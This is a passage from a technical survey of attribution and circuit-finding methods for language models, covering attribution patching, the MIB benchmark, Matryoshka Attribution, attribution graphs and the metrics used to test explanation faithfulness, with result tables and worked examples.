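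The correction nearly eliminates the error on some tasks, but on the factual task both it and integrated gradients leave most of the error in place. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. GIM, the modified gradient method that ranked words well, was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, though it was not designed to estimate the size of single components' effects.

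Attribution patching can rank components fairly well even when its estimates of their effect sizes are far off. On the factual task with Gemma-2-2B, its estimates for the most important components were off by half the range, but its ranking of all heads had a Kendall's τ of 0.72 with the true ranking.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers long tested such methods on models, tasks and measures of their own choosing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to make the results comparable. Its main track tests how well methods find a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform a task. A circuit can be made up of nodes (whole attention heads or feed-forward blocks) or edges (the connections between them).

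The four tasks are completing indirect-object sentences, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model can do it, so GPT-2 is paired only with the indirect-object task.

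To test a circuit, one patches everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt. If the circuit contains all that matters, the model should still give the original answer. Let m be the logit of the original answer minus that of the counterfactual answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

In the example with Mary and John, the full model has a difference of 3. With an empty circuit, every activation comes from the counterfactual run, so the difference is −3. A circuit with a difference of 1.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5/6 = 0.75.

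Faithfulness depends on how large a circuit one allows. The benchmark therefore ranks all components by a method's scores, builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network to all of it, and plots faithfulness against size. It takes two scores from this curve:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and the score favours components that help the model give the original answer.
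- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and a circuit loses points for exceeding the full model's behaviour as well as for falling short of it.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a circuit they had specified in advance. That model's column in the table shows how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect. The other columns show CMD.

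| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

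Information flow routes compares the vectors that components write and read in a single run, without a counterfactual. It usually beat random scores but did much worse than attribution patching on the real models, which supports the case for using counterfactuals. But exact activation patching did worse than its approximation everywhere except on GPT-2, and worse than chance on the known circuit. This may be partly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. They also describe a deeper problem, which is that the method measures the effect of patching each edge alone, while the benchmark patches many together.

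### Two flaws in the area score

Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. First, it has no upper limit. Some components work against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. If such a circuit had a logit difference of 9 in the example with Mary and John, its faithfulness would be 12/6 = 2. A very high faithfulness at one circuit size can make up for values below 1 at others.

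Second, the score measures circuit size on a linear scale, although most of the ten sizes are very small. Circuits with up to 1 percent of the components are the most useful as explanations, but they make up less than 1 percent of the range, while circuits with at least half the components make up half of it. If components are added in random order, faithfulness typically stays near 0 until the circuit contains half the network, then rises to 1 when it contains all of it. The area under that rise is a triangle of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so a method with no information scores about 0.25.

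Arora and colleagues propose a second measure, compactness. It is the share of prompts for which the circuit scores the original answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives small circuits much more weight. Compactness cannot exceed 1 and, unlike the logit difference, does not measure how far apart the two scores are.

### Matryoshka Attribution

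Activation patching and attribution patching both score each component separately. Matryoshka Attribution instead learns the scores by patching all components at once, to different degrees. Each component has one score, which starts at 0, and a mask value between 0 and 1. At a mask value of 1, the component works normally, and at 0 it takes its value from the counterfactual run. In between, its output is a weighted average of the two. One training step goes as follows:

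1. Draw a random budget k, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Turn the scores into mask values that add up to k. Each mask value is σ(score + c), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function and the same number c applies to every component.
3. Run the model with these mask values and measure how strongly it still prefers the original answer.
4. Use the gradient to change the scores so that this preference grows.

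Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask value rises with the budget, so the larger circuit contains the smaller one, like the Russian dolls the method is named after. The budget changes at every training step, so one set of scores has to work for circuits of all sizes. Earlier methods for learning masks needed separate training for each size, which took about 50 times as much compute.

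The first training step has an exact relation to integrated gradients. Since all N scores start at 0, every component has the same mask value, t = k/N, and the model is a fraction t of the way from the counterfactual run to the original one. Let G(t) be a component's input times gradient at that point. The first update to its score is proportional to

t(1 − t) × (G(t) − average of G(t) over all components)

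Averaging over random budgets means averaging over t from 0 to 1, as integrated gradients does along its path. The factor t(1 − t) gives the middle of the path more weight, and a different distribution of budgets removes this factor. Subtracting the average shifts all scores equally, so their order stays the same. In expectation, one step of plain gradient descent therefore gives the same ranking as a weighted form of integrated gradients, apart from an error that shrinks as N grows.

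After the first step, the mask values differ, and each gradient measures what a component adds while the lower-ranked ones are partly patched. The method can therefore capture the effects of combinations that a straight path from baseline to input never reaches. Arora and colleagues also show that the final scores are neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem for integrated gradients does not apply to them.

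In September 2026 the edge version led the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It was ahead on every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 percent. CPR is almost the average height of the faithfulness curve, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits moved the logit difference, on average, more than five times as far from the empty circuit as the full model does. In the example with Mary and John, the difference would be about 31 instead of 3. The method is evidently very good at finding components that favour the right answer, but circuits that exaggerate a preference this much do not reproduce what the model does.

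Matryoshka Attribution has a smaller lead on compactness. It either beat integrated gradients or did slightly worse, depending on the kind of component. Sampling small budgets more often let it beat integrated gradients, but made its CPR somewhat worse.

Arora and colleagues also compared how different methods rank whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The weaker gradient methods ranked the attention heads similarly to Matryoshka Attribution, but not the feed-forward blocks. Exact patching, AttnLRP and other strong methods ranked both similarly to Matryoshka Attribution, which suggests that the weaker methods rank the feed-forward blocks incorrectly. The gradient for a block's output passes through all later layers, where Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching arises. The incorrect rankings may therefore come from those layers rather than from the nonlinearity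 inside the blocks.

### Why attribution graphs hold attention fixed

Heads and feed-forward blocks are large units that do many unrelated things, so identifying the important ones explains little about how a model reached its answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use smaller units. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks using "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

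An edge in the graph should measure how much one feature contributed to another. This is only well defined if the contributions add up. Attention prevents that because a feature can change both the value a head takes from a token and the weight the head gives that token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the attention weights and the scaling factors at the values they had on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and an edge is the first feature's activation multiplied by a gradient. CP-LRP, the simpler form of layer-wise relevance propagation, also holds these two quantities constant.

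The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one example, a small 18-layer language model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces each of these letters to its word, but "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where heads attend.

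A graph describes the substitute network, which may work differently from the model. On a test set of prompts, the largest substitute for this 18-layer model chose the same next token as the model only half the time. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added correction terms that made the outputs match exactly, but the substitute may still produce those outputs by a different mechanism. They therefore changed features in the real model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses mostly matched the predictions.

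### Why a head attends where it does

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues describe prompts for which the missing information makes a graph useless. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

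If each hidden state is a sum of features, an attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (interaction of feature i at the query with feature j at the key)

Kamath and colleagues list the largest terms for the heads that carried the information. In the "Sally" example, these heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of these heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". In a multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to an option because its tokens carried a "correct answer" feature.

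This method explains the scores before the softmax, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Researchers still have to look by hand for features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. The method also relies on features from sparse autoencoders. In the benchmark's second track, which tests whether methods can locate a given concept in a hidden state, such features did no better than the raw entries of the vector.

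A single attention head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads that can each write in only one direction. About a quarter of these corresponded to functions that the original model had spread over several heads, so the attention pattern of any one original head could mislead. On the prompt "36+62=", three of the small heads in Llama-3.1-8B picked out the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, a combination that only 36 satisfies.

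Other researchers look for the causes of attention in the query and key matrices, without training a substitute network. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, multiply the two matrices and split the product into its main directions. In a small model whose features they could observe, these directions matched the features that made the head attend, and they prove that this match should occur under fairly general conditions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they could test only an indirect prediction, which held. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the causes of attention in a single forward pass, without patching. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* uses a statistical method to find readable subspaces.

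### Objections and replies

A patched model may be in a state that no text would produce. Zeroing a head's output is the most obvious case, and later layers may respond to the strange input instead of to the missing information. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset reduces the risk, as Kadem and Zheng note. Activations from a counterfactual prompt are safer still, since the model produces them when it runs on that prompt. The combination can still be unnatural, because one head's output then comes from a prompt in which Mary gave the apple, while the rest of the network is processing a prompt in which John did.

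Another difficulty is that models compensate for interventions. If two heads supply the same information, patching either one alone changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng cite a study by Michel and colleagues, who removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most mattered little. Kamath and colleagues observed compensation directly. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of heads to change the model's answer, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. Patching components together, as Matryoshka Attribution does, is the best available way to address this, but a complete account would require testing every combination, which means more than a million runs for only 20 components.

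Several circuits can also fit a task equally well. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found redundant paths for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2. On the same task, activation patching and two versions of attribution patching had almost the same CMD, between 0.02 and 0.03, but differed widely on the model with a known circuit. A good faithfulness score therefore shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that it is the one the model uses. Researchers can make the choice of circuit less arbitrary by comparing methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods and dropping components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark.

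The last objection is that intervening takes too much compute, and the replies to this one are the strongest. Researchers can rank all components with attribution patching and reserve more compute-intensive methods for the doubtful cases. Zhang and Wang flag a component when the second-order term is large relative to the estimate. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The test flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Correcting only flagged components gave 97 percent of the improvement for 28 percent of the compute. The test also produces many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the estimates it flagged were that far off. To check for errors that such tests miss, *AtP* suggests patching random groups of the low-ranked components, which gives a statistical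 limit on how large an overlooked effect could be.

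## How faithfulness is measured and why rankings change with the metric

Explanation methods can give the same word opposite rankings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the example of a BERT classifier applied to a film review that contains the name "Eastwood". Gradient length ranks the name highest of all tokens, input times gradient and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients ranks it in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on actors' names would not know what to conclude. Such conflicts are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5.

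Tests of faithfulness are meant to settle these conflicts, but they often favour different methods, because each test defines the right answer differently.

### Agreement with leave-one-out effects or other explanations

The most direct test, leave-one-out, compares a word's score with the change in output when that word alone is removed. It equates a word's importance with its effect when every other word is present, so it favours methods that estimate this effect. It fails when words duplicate each other. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "awful" or "dreadful", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both words, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The test therefore gives each word an effect of 0, even though the output depends on them.

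Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that no pair of scores for such a model can both match the individual effects and add up to the joint effect. The linear datamodeling score, one of the measures used for AT2, reduces this problem by removing random sets of words, some of which include both duplicates.

A weaker test treats another explanation as correct and measures agreement with it, as Jain and Wallace did when they compared attention with gradients. This favours methods whose formulas are similar to that of the reference explanation. Sarpong and Commey list several pairs of methods that coincide under certain conditions. For example, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network, converges to integrated gradients for small changes in the input. Two such methods would agree even if both were wrong about the model.

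### Deletion, insertion and label flips

Deletion tests remove words in order of rank and measure how fast the output falls. Insertion tests start from an empty or masked text and add the words back, so a good ranking restores the output quickly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies two measures of this kind to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Both measures are based on the assumption that removing inputs with high scores lowers the probability of the original output.

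These tests remove words cumulatively, so they can detect duplicates once both are gone. They tend to favour methods that distinguish support from opposition.

A variant counts how many removals it takes to change the predicted label, as Serrano and Smith did with hidden states. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) applied it to BERT and two related models. The table shows the average share of tokens they had to remove, so lower is better. "Attention" is the last layer's attention from the classification token, averaged over heads.

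| Ranking | Film sentiment | News topics | Medical evidence | Reading comprehension | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Input times gradient | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

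Raw attention was best or tied for best on four of the five datasets, while input times gradient was close to random on three. Even the best rankings often required removing 40 percent or more of the text, so none of these methods gave a short list of decisive words.

### Why deletion scores differ between models

Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained versions of these models to attend to keywords chosen by a separate algorithm. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the new models' labels flipped after fewer words were removed, and they took this as a sign that the explanations were more faithful. But the labels may have flipped sooner simply because the new models rely on fewer words. Edin and colleagues list the paper among eleven studies whose comparisons between models may be misleading.

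They show the problem with two linear models that each take four features, all equal to 1:

- In the first model, the features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.
- In the second, they contribute 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

Both models output 1, and these contributions are the perfect explanation of each. If we remove the features from highest to lowest contribution, the first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by a total of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The perfect explanation therefore gets a lower comprehensiveness score for the first model, only because that model spreads its reliance over more features.

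Interactions between features also affect the score. When a model needs only one of two features, as with "awful" and "dreadful", removing just one has no effect, so even the best possible ranking scores poorly. In another example, the highest possible score was 0.60 for a model built from such "or" rules and 0.925 for one built from "and" rules.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could give for that model and input:

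normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step can approximate them. With BERT, this search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512.

One study tested twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible comprehensiveness was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores to account for this difference often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. Kendall's τ between the model rankings before and after normalisation was as low as 0.25. The rankings of methods within a model hardly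 changed, with a τ between 0.81 and 0.99.

Most comparisons of attention and gradients rank methods on the same model, so this problem has little effect on them. It matters more for averages over several models, such as those reported for GIM, because models with a wide range of possible scores influence the average more.

### Unnatural inputs

A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may never have seen one with half its words missing, so removing words may change its output because the text is unfamiliar, not because the evidence is gone. Madsen and colleagues account for this in their definition of faithfulness. It requires that an explanation's scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and that training has prepared the model for those interventions. They argue that gradient methods fail the first condition and that methods based on removing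 words usually fail the second.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares four ways of removing the words an explanation method ranks highest. One uses a language model to replace them with words that fit the text. The other three replace them with a neutral token such as a mask, delete them, or block attention to them. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model, these three often produced inputs that counted as unlike its normal data, while the fluent replacements did not. The rankings of explanation methods were consistent when the replacements were fluent but differed significantly with the other three techniques. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also finds that rankings from deletion and insertion tests depend heavily on what replaces the removed features.

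AT2 blocks attention to remove text in both training and evaluation, so this concern applies to its results too. But replacing text with a fluent alternative measures something different from removing it. Replacing "terrible" with "great" measures the difference between the two words, which is larger than the effect of having no adjective. Shilpika and colleagues average over all possible tokens so that their method doesn't depend on one replacement.

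### Retraining after removal

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on the altered texts. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for image classifiers. They removed the top-ranked features from the data, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy fell.

Chrysostomou and Aletras used the reverse test, training new classifiers on only the 10 or 20 percent of tokens that ranked highest by attention. Compared with training on the full text, the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.92 on news topics, from 0.91 to 0.83 on film sentiment, and from 0.58 to 0.48 on tweets.

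Retraining tests assume that words useful to the retrained model were also important to the original. They favour any signal that finds words informative about the label, whether or not the original model used them. They can also underrate a faithful explanation. If a review repeats a point and the original model used only the first mention, the retrained model can learn from the second after the first is removed, and its accuracy barely falls.

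### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* added artificial tokens to reviews and online comments and let those tokens determine the label. In the simplest case, one token means "positive" and another "negative". In the two harder cases, the label depends on whether two tokens appear together or on their order.

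The paper then tested the models on texts whose labels followed the shortcut, to check that they had learned these rules. These models were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The shortcut tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, so a faithful method should rank them first.

The table shows each method's precision, the share of shortcut tokens that it ranked at the top, as a range over the datasets. When a shortcut has two tokens, a method that always ranks only one of them at the top scores 0.5.

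| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or "unknown" baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

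Gradient length, which many researchers considered too crude because it has no sign, did best on BERT and worst on most of the LSTM tests. The BERT result doesn't hold for all transformers, since Arras and colleagues later found gradient length barely better than chance at finding the subject of a verb on Llama. The BERT and LSTM tests scored methods only on locating the decisive tokens, so they didn't penalize a method for failing to show which class those tokens support, and they did not include attention.

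Later work has planted more natural shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) made actors' names predict the label of film reviews. Interventions showed that feed-forward blocks in early layers process the names, and later attention heads then attend to them and change the prediction. An attribution method based on those heads separated shortcut names from other names better than the alternatives. Gradients did poorly in *TracLLM* (2025), which traces outputs to malicious text planted in long contexts.

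When researchers plant evidence in an input, they know which tokens an explanation should identify. But these tests cover only an unusually simple case, in which one or two tokens decide the prediction, whereas an ordinary prediction may depend a little on many words. Identifying the planted text doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to its own model, since Llama's attention weights also highlighted the text that had misled GPT-5, a different model.

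### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. To test their sizes as well, Zhao and Aletras introduced "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which treat each score as a probability. If a word has a score of 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding with probability 0.9 and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test removes it with probability 0.9. Let D be the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after this change, and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

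soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀

For both measures, higher is better. Comprehensiveness can exceed 1, because removing some words can change the output more than removing them all.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a bias in these measures. A method that gives words high scores keeps more of them in the sufficiency test, so the output changes less, even if the method ranks the words poorly. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words on average, compared with 18 to 21 for four gradient methods, 17 for raw attention and 8 for value zeroing. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.032 to 0.089 for those methods.

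Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.50, and their squares, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, average 0.36. Methods that give these two sets of scores rank the words identically, but the first keeps more words in the original sufficiency test. After the correction, both methods have the same scores at every π. Huang and Chan vary π between 0 and 1 and take the area under the resulting curve.

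### Grad-ELLM and its results

Huang and Chan also propose Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. For each layer, token i has the score

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ · (g · vᵢ))

where vᵢ is the token's value vector and g is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output. If λᵢ were the attention weight, this would be the positive part of attention times gradient. Grad-ELLM instead takes the match between query and key before the softmax and rescales it so that the lowest in the text is 0 and the highest is 1. It then combines the scores from several layers.

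The rescaling spreads credit more widely because the softmax exaggerates differences. In the three-token head from the earlier examples, the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scores before the softmax are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The rescaled values are 1, 0.61 and 0, so Grad-ELLM gives the tokens 0.10, 0.61 and 0.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Grad-ELLM led on comprehensiveness, and no method led consistently on sufficiency. Most methods beat random scores only at settings that kept more than half of the words. Perhaps a text with most of its embeddings zeroed is too damaged for the choice of words to matter much. Results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five datasets, were similar:

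| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Input times gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Value zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |

Grad-ELLM's lead over raw attention on comprehensiveness is tiny and comes from one dataset, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Without BoolQ, raw attention would lead by 0.402 to 0.392. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each model and dataset based on Grad-ELLM's scores on these same measures, an advantage the other methods did not have.

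An earlier draft of the paper, which used all 32 layers and 3 random samples per text instead of 15, reported different results. Grad-ELLM led on sufficiency with both smaller models. On comprehensiveness, random scores beat every method on Mistral (0.548, against 0.491 for Grad-ELLM) and came a close second on Llama. Even in the 70B results, random scores beat input times gradient and integrated gradients on comprehensiveness. The correction removes a bias, but a measure is a weak basis for ranking methods if random scores can do this well on it.

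Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, measuring how often the predicted label flipped. A good ranking causes many flips in deletion and leaves few in insertion. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the three datasets:

| Method | Film reviews, deletion | Film reviews, insertion | BoolQ, deletion | BoolQ, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
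| Raw attention, last layer | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Input times gradient | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Some apparent disagreements between metrics are differences between tasks, which averaging can hide. Within each dataset, deletion and insertion agree on whether attention or input times gradient is better. Attention is better on both measures for film reviews and SST2, and input times gradient is better on both for BoolQ. The same holds for Mistral. Averaged over all three datasets, however, attention is better on deletion and input times gradient is better on insertion.

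### Letting attention readjust or holding it fixed

When a test removes a word, the remaining words usually receive different attention weights. Huang and Chan call this dynamic routing, and all the results above use it. They also ran a fixed-routing version, in which the model reuses the attention weights from the original text. A removed word then affects the output only through the information it supplied, not by changing the attention weights.

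In the three-token head, removing the first token can raise or lower the output, depending on whether the attention weights are recomputed. The tokens' values add 0.1, 1.0 and −2.0 to the output at full weight. With attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the output is 0.16. Zeroing the first token's embedding sets both its value and its score before the softmax to zero. The weights change to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the output rises to 0.20. If the weights are held fixed and only the value is zeroed, the output falls to 0.10.

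| Effect of zeroing the embedding | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention readjusts | −0.04 | 0.34 | −0.20 |
| Attention held fixed | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The first token opposes the output in one test and supports it in the other. The second row equals attention weight times value. CP-LRP gives the same result because it treats attention weights as constants, so in a single head it is correct by definition under fixed routing. AttnLRP also credits words for attracting or directing attention, which counts as an error under fixed routing.

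Huang and Chan's results with fixed routing, again averaged over five datasets, were:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, sufficiency | Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness | Mistral-7B, sufficiency | Mistral-7B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.482 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.602 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.569 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.609 |
| Gradient | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.553 | 0.644 |
| Input times gradient | 0.582 | 0.523 | 0.551 | 0.611 |
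| Value zeroing | 0.574 | 0.532 | 0.533 | 0.609 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.527 | 0.664 |

Grad-ELLM now does worse than raw attention on three of the four measures, and its lead on the fourth comes entirely from SST2. Its advantage on comprehensiveness may therefore depend on letting attention readjust. Huang and Chan conclude that raw attention is a poor attribution method, because some words with high weights have little effect on the output even under fixed routing. Input times gradient beat raw attention on all four measures, but by at most 0.013.

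Whether attention should receive credit depends partly on what question the explanation should answer. A test of what would happen if a sentence were missing must let attention readjust, because deleting the sentence would change the attention weights. Holding the weights fixed suits the narrower question of which words supplied the information the model used on this run. But it misses the influence of words that mainly direct attention to other words, even if that influence was important to the answer.

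## Which signal best predicts the effect of removing text

Users of language models often want to know whether a model would have given the same answer without a particular sentence. Removing the sentence and rerunning the model (an ablation) answers this, but it takes a forward pass for each sentence, so researchers look for a signal that predicts the result from one or two passes. Two comparisons from 2026 seem to contradict each other about attention. In one, average attention weights ranked the words of a passage almost as well as the best method tested, while in the other they explained less than 1 percent of the variation in ablation effects.

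### How Layer-wise Target Propagation works

The favourable result comes from Jantsch and colleagues, who were testing their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation. As it passes the answer's unembedding vector backwards through the layers, the method computes an "effective target" at every position, which is the direction in which the hidden state there would have to move to raise the answer's logit:

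target below a block = target above the block + target passed back through the block

The first term comes from the residual connection. To compute the second, the method treats the block as linear and keeps the activations from the forward pass fixed. When the method reaches the input, it scores each token by the dot product of the token's embedding and the effective target at that position.

An attention head passes the target back through its values, keys and queries. By default the values get a weight of ½, and the keys and queries get ¼ each. With the same symbols as in the earlier formulas for a single head, a token gets this score through its value and key:

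½ av + ¼ s · a(v − o)

For the second token of the three-token head used in earlier examples, this is ½ × 0.30 + ¼ × 1.10 × 0.252 = 0.22. AttnLRP gives the same number because the two methods divide credit within a head the same way at the default weights. Jantsch and colleagues took the softmax step from AttnLRP but did not include AttnLRP in their comparison, so their results don't show whether the new method improves on it.

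### Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Jantsch and colleagues ran the comparison on three tasks. In Known 1000, the model completes factual statements, and they kept only the statements it completed correctly. In SQuAD v2.0, it answers questions about a passage whose answers are at most two words long. In IMDb, it classifies short film reviews as positive or negative. To blank a token, they set its embedding to zero. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, after they blanked the top-ranked tokens (disruption, lower is better) or all the others (recovery, higher is better).

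| Method | Known 1000, disruption | Known 1000, recovery | SQuAD, disruption | SQuAD, recovery | IMDb, disruption | IMDb, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 84.4 | 85.9 |
| Last-layer attention | 5.3 | 24.8 | 22.0 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 91.6 |
| Average attention | 6.6 | 25.8 | 17.1 | 89.5 | 79.9 | 91.4 |
| Attention rollout | 13.3 | 15.7 | 40.6 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 92.5 |
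| Gradient | 12.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Input times gradient | 12.6 | 21.3 | 34.1 | 63.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 92.4 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 5.8 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 92.5 | 69.3 | 99.5 |

On the combined score reported earlier (recovery minus disruption), Layer-wise Target Propagation scored slightly higher than average attention on SQuAD (74.8 against 72.4) and clearly higher on Known 1000 and IMDb. Plain gradients, which the earlier table left out, scored 10.8 on Known 1000, −3.3 on SQuAD and 0.1 on IMDb. They did worse than a random ranking on SQuAD and IMDb.

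Attention did even better on disruption, the half of the test that measures the effect of removing important text. Average attention had the lowest disruption on SQuAD, and last-layer attention had the lowest on Known 1000. Layer-wise Target Propagation led on those two tasks because of its recovery scores, which measure whether the top-ranked words are enough to produce the answer. IMDb was the only task where it also clearly won on disruption. Blanking random words in a review still left the correct answer with an 84 percent probability, so most reviews probably contain more evidence than the model needs.

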